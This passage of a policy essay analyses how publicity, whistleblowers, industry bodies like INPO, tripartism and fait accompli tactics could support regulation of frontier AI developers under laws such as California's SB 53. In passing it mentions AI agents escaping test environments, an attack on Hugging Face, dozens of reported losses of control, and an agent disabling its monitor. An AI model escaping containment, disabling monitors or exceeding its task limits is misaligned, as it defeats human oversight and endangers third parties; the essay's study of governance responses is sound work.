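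In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989, and that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. The EPA says total reported releases fell by about 43% in the inventory's first eleven years.

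Audiences reacted in different ways. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* compared three polluting industries and found that investors rewarded electric utilities for lower emissions but did not punish them for higher ones. In the chemical industry, investors punished higher emissions but did not reward lower ones. Early research found that households ignored the data, but the economist Sanders found that people changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory expanded.

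It is hard to tell how much of the fall in releases the inventory caused, because there were no earlier records for comparison and the same plants faced other environmental rules. A refinery that installs equipment to meet a limit on one pollutant may also release less of several others, whether or not anyone reads the inventory. Bui investigated this problem in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* by linking petroleum refineries' reports to census data.

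The plants also write their own reports, and the law lets them estimate releases instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from government monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the reductions that plants claimed. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested that the figures were inaccurate. The reporting threshold distorts the trend too, because a plant that drops just below it disappears from the data. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts.

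A developer's transparency report has the same weakness, since the company both runs the tests and describes the results. De Marchi and Hamilton could check the plants' reports because the government had its own monitors. Outside evaluations would have to provide that check for AI models, and neither California nor New York requires them.

### When the victims are strangers

Financial economists have measured how much bad publicity costs a firm beyond its legal penalties. They take the fall in its market value when the news breaks, remove the part that reflects the wider market, and subtract the fine and any compensation. If a company worth £10 billion falls 2% more than market movements would predict, its shareholders lose an extra £200 million. If it is fined £20 million and pays no compensation, the other £180 million counts as lost reputation.

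British financial authorities once announced a case only after they had finished it and set the penalty, which made the data unusually clean for this method. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) narrowed 341 announcements from 2001 to early 2011 down to 40 that concerned listed firms and contained real news. On average, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

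Share prices reacted differently depending on whom the firm had wronged. In 26 cases, firms had wronged customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, and share prices fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. In the other 14, firms had wronged third parties, meaning people who did not trade with the firm, such as those harmed by money laundering. Share prices in these cases rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

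Fourteen cases is a small sample, and half of them were failures to report transactions to the authorities, which may have seemed too technical to matter. But those reporting failures are discouraging for a frontier AI regulator, because a missing report is the kind of breach that SB 53 creates. Armour and his co-authors also found that reputational losses were smaller for larger firms and unrelated to the size of the fine, so it would be wrong to assume that a $1 million fine brings a $9 million reputational loss.

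Environmental violations show a similar gap in a much larger sample. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that violators lost market value, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties. A summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, says that it covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by 1.69% on average when an allegation was first reported, and the part attributable to reputation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For fraud, by contrast, earlier work had attributed more than 90% of the cost to lost reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty.

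This may also explain why investors reacted to the toxics data. Polluters mostly harm their neighbours, so customers had little reason to leave, but high emissions could lead to lawsuits, clean-up costs and stricter rules. Investors may have been responding to these legal risks more than to public disapproval.

Armour and his co-authors concluded in a VoxEU column that legal penalties should be much larger when the victims are third parties. The American frontier AI laws address harm to third parties, but their maximum penalties are small.

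### Who would punish a developer for risking a catastrophe?

Applied to frontier AI, these findings support the following argument:

1. Customers, staff and investors punish a firm much more for wronging them than for wronging strangers.
2. Publicity costs a firm money mainly through those groups.
3. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer.
4. Publicity will therefore do less to make developers guard against catastrophes than against, say, leaks of customer data.

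The second premise leaves out politics. After publicity about the Hugging Face attack, California filed a lawsuit and lawmakers introduced stricter bills, both of which could cost OpenAI a great deal. But those costs come through the law, as they did for the polluters.

Customers sometimes react to harm that doesn't affect them directly. Johnson cites research showing that BP's fuel sales and margins fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, although few of its customers lived nearby. People may well react to a disaster that dominates the news for months, but a regulator wants them to react earlier, when a developer has skipped a test and no harm has occurred yet.

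Business customers are the group most likely to react, at least to some dangers. A bank that lets a coding agent work inside its network has to worry that the agent will ignore the limits of its task. The bank can therefore learn about its own risk from news that a developer's agents escaped from a test environment, even though the victim was somebody else. Customers have less reason to react when a model helps someone else with biological weapons, because the model works no worse for them. They may even press for less cautious models, since a cautious model also refuses some harmless questions from biologists.

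Recruits have considerable power because few people can do frontier research and several companies want to hire them. Workers in strongly unionised areas had similar power, which made OSHA's press releases effective. But unsafe factories endangered those workers themselves, while an AI researcher faces about the same risk from a catastrophe whichever company employs them. Many researchers also hold shares that gain value when their employer moves quickly.

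Investors have the most direct power but may have the least reason to use it, because they can lose no more than they have invested. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is at most $500 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would save society far more than it cost, but even fully informed shareholders would have a financial reason to oppose it.

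Share listings could change this a little. A listed company in the United States must tell investors about material risks, and both the authorities and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. A company that harms the public can therefore also face claims for misleading investors about that harm. After the 2010 spill, BP paid $525 million to settle federal charges that it had misled investors about how much oil was escaping. As private developers prepare to list their shares, their lawyers will have to check whether public claims about safety could mislead investors. However, securities law punishes deception rather than dangerous conduct, so a developer that frankly warned investors about a catastrophic risk and then took that risk would have met its duty to inform them.

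The argument is stronger for weapons and other misuse by outsiders than for loss of control, which paying customers may fear could harm them too. Regulators can use that fear by publishing facts that matter to customers, such as whether an escaped agent had the same safeguards as the commercial product.

### Conditions for pressure to work

Publicity needs three things to change a firm's conduct. People must be able to compare firms, or compare one firm with a fixed standard. Someone with power over the firm must care about the result. And the firm must be able to fix the problem, since otherwise it can only dispute the criticism or hide the evidence.

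| Information | Comparable measure | Audience with power | Remedy within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Violations and fines set by inspectors | Workers, unions, some customers | Usually: repair the hazard |
| Toxics inventory | Weight of each chemical released, as the plant reports it | Investors, neighbours, legislators | Often: change the process |
| Published safety frameworks | Weak: developers choose their own thresholds | Attorneys General, some business customers | Yes: write clearer commitments and keep them |
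| Public company rankings | Good for disclosure, weak for conduct | Recruits, business customers, legislators | Yes for documents, uncertain for technical problems |
| Confidential incident reports | Possible, if officials standardise the form | Officials only | Depends on the incident |

The main weakness of safety frameworks is that they are hard to compare. If one developer sorts risk into three tiers and another uses "High" and "Critical", a customer cannot tell which has promised more. An authority could publish a short table of what each developer has committed to test and what it must do if a model fails, without dictating any threshold. DIGIT in New York can already write rules that add publication requirements, so it could ask developers to fill in the table themselves.

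Rankings make developers easier to compare by reducing many documents to a grade, as the Future of Life Institute's index does. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel (2010) found that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than others, especially when they had cheap ways to do so. A developer with a poor grade will probably publish a missing policy before it tackles a control problem that nobody knows how to solve. A grade can also rise faster than safety does, because reviewers see mostly documents. And a developer can be the best of nine companies without being safe enough. OSHA's cutoff avoided this problem because it depended on the size of a firm's own fine, not on its competitors' behavior.

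Safety grades may not protect the public even when they are easy to read, as restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County suggest. The county began requiring restaurants to display the grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) linked them to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) then showed that a large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California before the grades were introduced, and that admissions fell just as much in neighbouring counties without new grades.

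Confidential incident reports create no public pressure by design, so whatever they achieve will depend on what officials do with them.

### Publicity and candour

Publishing the incident reports would give them the public audience they lack, but it could also make them much less useful. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, hospitals and surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, and outcomes worsened for the sickest. A developer could similarly protect its record by skipping tests it expects to go badly.

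As with fines, a developer can compare the certain cost of reporting an incident with the uncertain cost of concealing it. Suppose news of an incident would cost the developer $50 million, and the public has a 10% chance of finding out if the developer conceals it. If the authority publishes every report, the developer saves $45 million on average by staying silent. If the authority publishes only concealed incidents, reporting costs the developer nothing, while staying silent still costs it $5 million on average.

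The older programmes fit this reasoning. Employers gained nothing by being less honest with OSHA, because it publicised what its own inspectors had found. Researchers have had reason to doubt the figures in the toxics inventory, which publicised what firms reported about themselves. Aviation regulators have long kept some safety reports confidential to avoid discouraging honest reporting.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Customers cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, and outside researchers cannot study it. When officials withhold an embarrassing report, both they and the firm escape criticism. People put at risk by an incident need to hear about it quickly, even if the developer suffers for it. For other incidents, the authority could publish a technical account once the developer has fixed the fault, without naming the company where possible.

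Incident counts would be the worst basis for a public ranking of developers. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control sounds alarming beside a rival that reports none, but the rival may not be looking. Regulators would do better to publish measures that improve when a developer is candid. One is whether the developer filed on time, which would also address a California legislator's complaint that nobody knows who is complying with SB 53. Another is the share of its known incidents that the developer found and reported before an outsider did. A developer can raise this share by monitoring its models more closely, and lowers it by hiding an incident that a victim later discovers.

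## Allies inside and outside the industry

Someone inside a company usually knows about an incident before any customer, journalist or official does, so a regulator with a small staff relies heavily on people willing to help it. A sympathetic stakeholder is a party that gains when others comply with a rule and can influence whether they do. Most members of the public don't qualify because they have no influence over a developer, even though they would gain if developers prevented a catastrophe. An investor with a board seat has considerable influence but may prefer an early release to a thorough test.

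| What the ally supplies | Who can supply it | Why they might help | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Current and former staff, contractors | Conscience, fear of sharing the blame | Their careers and shares depend on the company |
| Expertise | Evaluators, auditors, academics | Fees, research, professional reputation | They need contracts from developers or access to models |
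| Leverage | Business customers, insurers, investors | Their own exposure to losses | They have little reason to care about losses that fall on others |
| Example | Developers that already comply | A wish to see rivals bear the same costs | They may want rules that suit their own products |

### Employees who report wrongdoing

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the financial markets. In 82% of the cases in which the employee was named, that person lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

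Financial rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too. The study also covers only detected frauds, so it cannot show how many insiders stayed silent.

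The state frontier laws offer whistleblowers no reward. Even a 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, far less than the equity a senior researcher might give up by losing a job. The laws rely instead on protection from retaliation. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) described SB 53 as protecting whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks. But an engineer on a product team who saw an agent disable its monitor might not be among the risk staff the law specifically protects. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a violation of the law, though perhaps not a danger that breaks no rule. New York's general law covers both kinds of report and includes contractors and former employees, which partly makes up for the lack of a whistleblower clause in the RAISE Act.

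Confidentiality agreements used to be another obstacle. The Hill reported that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. SB 53 now prohibits contracts that would prevent the protected group from reporting, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Officials could make these rights more useful at little cost by publishing a plain guide to who is protected, by which law, and how to contact an investigator securely.

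### Tripartism

A regulator that deals with the same few firms for a long time can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve those firms' interests. Rotating officials and limiting their discretion can reduce this risk, but both undermine the familiarity and trust that responsive regulation needs.

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was tripartism, which adds a public-interest group to the relationship between the regulator and the firm. The group gets three rights:

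1. It can see all the information that the regulator has.
2. It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Giving outside groups the right to sue makes capturing an official less worthwhile. Suppose a developer faces a $10 million penalty and could persuade an official to drop the case, perhaps by hinting at a future job. The official's leniency is worth up to $10 million to the developer. If a group that knows about the breach has a 60% chance of suing successfully, that leniency is worth only $4 million. The developer could try to win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the group's role to be contestable, meaning that other groups could replace it if it became too friendly.

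They thought closeness between officials and firms was not always harmful. An official who overlooks a late form in return for a safeguard the law does not require may have made a good bargain for the public. A group that is present when they bargain can tell whether the firm really gave something in return.

American workplace safety law has a limited version of this arrangement, in which a workers' representative may accompany the inspector. David Weil (1991) found that unionised factories received more inspections, and more thorough ones, than factories without a union. Workers without a union had the same legal rights but were less likely to use them. The finding suggests that a right to take part achieves little unless an organisation has the staff and knowledge to use it. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, opponents of American nuclear plants had to acquire that knowledge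 themselves, learning to diagnose the faults of individual plants and studying regulatory law.

None of the three state frontier laws grants a public-interest group any of these rights. Because incident reports can be sensitive, a state could limit access to a few vetted representatives, who would read the reports on government premises under restrictions like those Illinois allows developers to place on auditors.

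Critics of tripartism doubt that such groups reliably represent the public. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a review of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argued that they had underestimated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders* accepted collaboration only on a small scale, one facility at a time, where participants share some interests and representatives answer to the people they speak for. Frontier AI has few enough firms to meet the condition of small scale. Accountability is harder to achieve, because the potential victims of a catastrophe include almost everyone, and AI safety organisations seldom have members who can vote their leaders out. Legislators could appoint representatives for fixed terms, so that groups have to compete for the position.

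### When one leading firm complies

A company that complies early can influence its competitors more than an outside group can, partly because it disproves the claim that compliance is impossible. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, about two weeks before the law took effect. But critics consider Anthropic's framework easy to comply with, and its example sets no higher standard than that framework.

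A company that supports a bill early also ends the industry's united opposition. Legislators who hear the same objection from every company may assume that all the experts share it. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). In Illinois the following May, OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, according to Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026).

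Illinois then kept its audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York first passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. In Illinois, three trade groups argued that an audit was premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods, but the two best-known developers did not join them. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The split in the industry probably helped. However, Illinois voted months after New York, when models were more capable and the danger was easier to see, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the companies' support.

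California's 2026 auditor bills were AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors, and SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for assessing AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted four business groups that had opposed AB 1405 because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. Together, the bills begin to supply what those groups said was missing. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills before the governor signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. SB 813 does not oblige developers to use an assessor, so its uptake depends largely on whether a leading company uses one first and its customers begin to expect the same from others.

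A company that has paid to comply has a reason to report competitors that have not. It can test their products, hires some of their former staff, and understands a system card better than most officials do. Suppose a developer would save $50 million by skipping a safeguard but lose $200 million if an authority punished it. With a 10% chance of punishment, its expected loss is $20 million, so skipping the safeguard saves money. If a competitor's complaint raises the chance to 40%, the expected loss rises to $80 million and complying is cheaper.

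Complaints from competitors have led to important cases in other fields. The EU's antitrust action against Microsoft, which led to a fine of €497 million in 2004, began when Sun Microsystems complained that Microsoft would not share technical information. AI developers could likewise report competitors under the frontier laws, but a developer with unreported incidents of its own might fear retaliation and stay silent. An authority could reduce that fear by accepting confidential complaints and checking them independently.

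### Why supporters still want a law

A company can want a safeguard and still refuse to adopt it alone. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million to install and prevents accidents that the developer would pay $30 million to avoid. If competitors don't install it, the delay from installing it also costs the developer $50 million in lost sales. The developer would then be $40 million worse off if it acted alone, but $10 million better off under a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic (2025) made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53, warning that without the law developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

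In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta applied this reasoning to the pace of AI development. In a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed on the first day. Within two days more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which described a growing consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

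The letter helps officials by weakening the argument that only outsiders who do not understand the technology want limits on it, and by identifying many people with relevant expertise who might advise or join a regulator. But signing carried little risk once employers had endorsed the letter, and it committed nobody to report an incident or delay a model. The signatories also asked only for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. Some of them run their companies and could have ordered smaller precautions, such as giving an outside evaluator full access, without waiting for the federal government.

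### How nuclear operators policed one another

This kind of common interest led the American nuclear industry to create a lasting organisation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. Something similar had happened at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached them. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, a presidential commission recommended changes across the industry, which the political scientist Joseph Rees later grouped into four themes: management involvement, systems of norms, learning from experience, and professionalism. Before the end of 1979, the companies that ran the reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

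Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how INPO worked and calls the result "communitarian regulation". The title refers to the operators' shared fate. After another meltdown, the public would not have distinguished carefully between companies, and the government might have closed every plant. A well-run company therefore had a financial reason to worry about a badly run one across the country.

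INPO turned that worry into pressure. It sent a team to each plant, usually every year or two, and included experienced staff from other companies, who could recognise both good work and excuses. The team spent about two weeks watching people work and compared what it saw with INPO's standards. INPO then graded the plant and discussed the findings with the company's chief executive. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learned how one another's plants had done, so the head of a poorly rated company had to face colleagues whose business he was endangering. The industry's mutual insurer also took INPO's ratings into account, so a poor grade directly cost the company money.

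Pressure from other operators sometimes failed without government backing. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The order gave the company's directors a strong reason to listen when INPO then brought them its criticism of the company's leaders, and the chief executive and president both left in 1988. The NRC also kept its own inspectors at the plants and could punish an operator that ignored INPO, so operators had reason to take advice from fellow engineers seriously.

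Safety indicators improved considerably over this period. Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC imposed many new requirements after the accident and operators lost money on every unplanned shutdown.

The arrangement also had weaknesses. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a watchdog group's report from the 1990s, found that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the earlier valve fault, discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressure, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in time.

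INPO also kept its plant reports confidential to encourage frank criticism. A public-interest group sued to obtain INPO reports held by the NRC, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them. This arrangement is almost the opposite of tripartism, since the group had neither the information nor a place in the negotiations. Confidentiality may have made operators more honest, but outsiders could not check whether INPO and the NRC were doing their jobs.

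### The proposal for an industry-funded AI body

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body to review frontier AI models, with money and much of its expertise coming from the industry. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, bases the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before entering the American market. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

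Hassabis' proposal also quickly won praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a report that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA three days after Hassabis published his. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis' plan with Amodei's, which would give government a stronger role through a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that had the power from its first day to block a release.

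INPO's history suggests that Hassabis' proposed body should also look at daily operations. INPO's teams watched how people ran their plants, whereas his body would mainly test finished models shortly before release. It might therefore have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because the models were experimental and the failure was in how OpenAI contained and monitored them. Reviewers from other developers could visit a company to examine its test environments and incident logs, but they would need strict limits on how much of its research they could see.

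The second is to have a strong public regulator from the start. INPO worked alongside an agency that could already close a plant, and FINRA can expel a stockbroker from the business. During the voluntary stage, a developer could withdraw from Hassabis' body after a bad result and lose only some goodwill. The electricity companies had less reason to hide lessons from one another, because most had regional monopolies. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a reviewer may learn something at one company that helps another win them. Permanent staff who were banned from moving directly to a rival of the company they reviewed would be safer than borrowed engineers.

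### Bootleggers and Baptists

The main objection to relying on friendly companies is that they may support a rule because it hurts their competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle (1983) named this problem "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their lawful competitors had to close. Yandle argued that many regulations last because they have both kinds of supporter.

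Such a coalition can help a rule pass but also distort it. In 1977 environmental groups and eastern coal producers backed changes to American air pollution law that led new power stations to install expensive equipment for removing sulphur, even if they burned cleaner coal from the west. This helped the eastern producers keep more of the market for their high-sulphur coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler (1981) argued that the policy cost billions of dollars more than necessary and could make the air dirtier in some places.

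AI companies could gain from regulation in a similar way. Suppose an annual audit costs every developer $5 million. That would be 1% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, but about 0.01% for one that brings in $40 billion. The revenue threshold exempts startups for now, but the head of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, warned in Illinois that fast-growing companies would soon reach it.

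Some campaigners and companies have also shared a funder. Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy has financed many AI safety organisations, was an early investor in Anthropic. This is a reason for officials to seek advice from people outside that circle, including academics, unions and smaller developers, though it does not make those organisations wrong.

As with OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53, officials can judge an ally's proposal without determining the ally's motive. They can ask which clause benefits the ally and whether the public would be less safe without it. A duty to report every loss of control, for example, would burden Anthropic as much as any other developer. A requirement to use a particular monitoring method would deserve more suspicion if the company that proposed it already owned the technology. Under Hassabis' plan, established developers would help design the first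 tests, so they might know more about them than a newcomer. The body would later write its own secret tests, which would remove much of that advantage.

Anthropic, the state's emergency agency, the Secure AI Project and Senate Republicans all helped shape the amendments to the Illinois bill. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit but delayed the start by a year. Schweikert's report does not show which of them requested which change. If legislatures published each request with the name of the organisation behind it, voters could see what an ally had asked for in return for its support.

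### Safeguards against capture

Keeping the industry at a distance would prevent some capture but leave officials badly informed. Reiss (2012) argues that firms can help a regulator avoid unintended harm, and that researchers should investigate when close relationships serve the public instead of condemning them all. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) recommends bringing more groups into the process rather than insulating regulators further. But an open invitation favours organisations that can afford to send people. SB 813 calls for working groups on safety standards (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), and large developers can easily staff every one. California could pay the expenses of academics and civil society groups so they can attend too.

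Dividing the power to appoint members also makes a body harder to capture. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-seat commission, reserved two seats for businesses that develop or use AI, and let the governor appoint most of the members. After the advocacy group Encode objected, the bill's author agreed to let each house of the legislature fill one seat.

The best evidence on auditors concerns who pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were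 about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most.

In Illinois the developer hires its own auditor, who may be tempted to go easy on it to be hired again the next year. California's AB 1405, in the version described on CalMatters' *AB 1405* page, addresses a different temptation by barring auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while they are auditing it. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for evaluators and would leave them generally free to publish concerns about a developer's conduct. A state could combine these ideas by charging large developers a fee, as New York and Illinois already do to fund their administration, and using part of it to assign and pay auditors itself.

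## Fait accompli strategies

A fait accompli is a unilateral step that puts a new arrangement in place before opponents can block it and is hard to undo afterwards. A government may prefer this to recruiting allies, which takes time that opponents can use to weaken or postpone a rule. Once the government has acted, firms must decide whether undoing the step is worth the trouble. The American government came close to this in June 2026, when it had OpenAI limit who could use a new model weeks before the government had settled the rules for such requests. Developers do much the same when they release a product that no rule yet covers.

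### The idea in the study of conflict

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling borrowed the "last clear chance" doctrine from accident law. The doctrine holds responsible whichever party could still have prevented a collision when the other no longer could. Schelling observed that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that arranges the situation in its own favour and leaves the other with the last chance to avoid it. Oran Young described the fait accompli as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate" (quoted in War on the Rocks).

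In a 2017 article, the political scientist Dan Altman defined a fait accompli as a limited gain that one side imposes at another's expense, expecting the other to give way rather than escalate. The tactic can work because a small loss is often not worth a war. Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021), citing Altman's work, notes that states were about nine times as likely to gain territory this way as by making threats. Altman's latest book finds that large conquests have waned since 1945 while small seizures have persisted, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

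Unlike a fait accompli, a threat changes nothing until someone carries it out. If an Attorney General warns a developer that she will sue unless it publishes a missing assessment, the developer can wait to see whether she means it. Schelling wrote that a threat meant to make someone act needs a deadline, since otherwise the other side can delay indefinitely.

A fait accompli changes the opponent's situation, whereas a binding commitment restricts the side that makes it, though a single action can do both. In Schelling's classic example of commitment, an army burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat. A legislature would make such a commitment if it required a regulator to fine every late report without exception.

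Gradual tightening, or "salami tactics", is a series of faits accomplis, each too small to provoke a serious response. Schelling compared it to a child who is told to stay out of the water but dangles his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. A regulator could start with a short yearly form and add a few questions each year. But opponents may notice the pattern and respond to the accumulated changes, as the United States eventually did to the Soviet build-up in Cuba.

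A step is a fait accompli only if its opponents had no real opportunity to block it beforehand. An ordinary statute does not qualify, however unwelcome it is. The industry had two years to lobby over California's frontier AI bills, for example, and won large concessions.

### When a firm will fight

Once a rule is in force, a firm that dislikes it has to go to court, lobby for repeal or openly refuse to comply. Let w be the chance that this succeeds, V the benefit to the firm of reversing the rule and K the cost of fighting. The firm fights if

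w × V > K.

Suppose a new evaluation duty would cost a developer $60 million to set up a testing unit and $40 million to run it over the next few years. The developer thinks a $20 million campaign would have a 40% chance of overturning the duty. Its expected saving is 40% of $100 million, or $40 million, which is more than the campaign would cost, so it fights. The regulator can change that result by changing how much the developer would save by winning, its chance of winning, or the cost of the campaign.

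| Situation | Chance of success | Benefit of reversal | Expected gain | Cost of fighting | Does the developer fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is new | 40% | $100 million | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |
| The developer has already set up the unit | 40% | $40 million | $16 million | $20 million | No |
| The rule rests on a clear statutory power | 15% | $100 million | $15 million | $20 million | No |
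| Two other jurisdictions have adopted the rule | 40% | $100 million | $40 million | $45 million | No |

In the second row, reversal is worth less because the developer cannot recover the $60 million even if it wins. The last row overstates the developer's prospects, because the developer would have to win in all three places to be free of the duty and has less than a 40% chance of doing so.

*Salami Tactics* adds future losses to this calculation. In its model, a rival accepts a loss when retaliating would do it more harm than losing the present and future influence it expects to save. A developer may likewise fight a rule that costs it little because it fears what will follow. If the developer in the second row believes that letting this duty stand would raise the chance of a licensing system by 25 percentage points, and that licensing would cost it $400 million, the benefit of reversal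 rises from $40 million to $140 million. The expected gain rises to $56 million, and the developer fights after all. A regulator therefore has reason to make the limits of a new duty clear.

Sunk spending protects some duties better than others. A reporting system costs most at the beginning, so a firm that has built one would save little if the duty were removed. Most of the cost of an evaluation that delays every release by a month comes later, so the firm will still want it removed. Firms can also ask a judge to suspend a rule before they spend anything. Some American courts treat compliance costs that a firm could never recover as irreparable harm, which is one of the grounds for a suspension, so the prospect of unrecoverable spending can help a firm stop a rule before that spending entrenches it.

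The comparison with territory is weakest after the firm gives in. A state can keep an island it has seized without the loser's help, but a regulator needs the developer's engineers to notice incidents and describe them honestly. A fait accompli can therefore make a firm stop fighting a duty to report and still leave the regulator with reports that contain little information.

### Acting before the rules are settled

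American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. Sometimes they can instead issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before they consider comments. The Commerce Department did this in October 2022 when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The whole rule took effect within two weeks. Congress had exempted export controls from the usual consultation and from most court review, so a lawsuit had little chance. The controls stayed in force after President Biden left office, although President Trump later allowed sales of some of the chips they had blocked. A 2021 federal order on automated-vehicle crashes also took effect without prior consultation.

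The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had a much weaker legal basis for the emergency rule it issued in November 2021. The rule required large employers to make their staff choose between vaccination against Covid-19 and weekly tests. The Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022 because the agency had probably exceeded its powers, and the agency withdrew it within two weeks, having gained nothing by acting fast.

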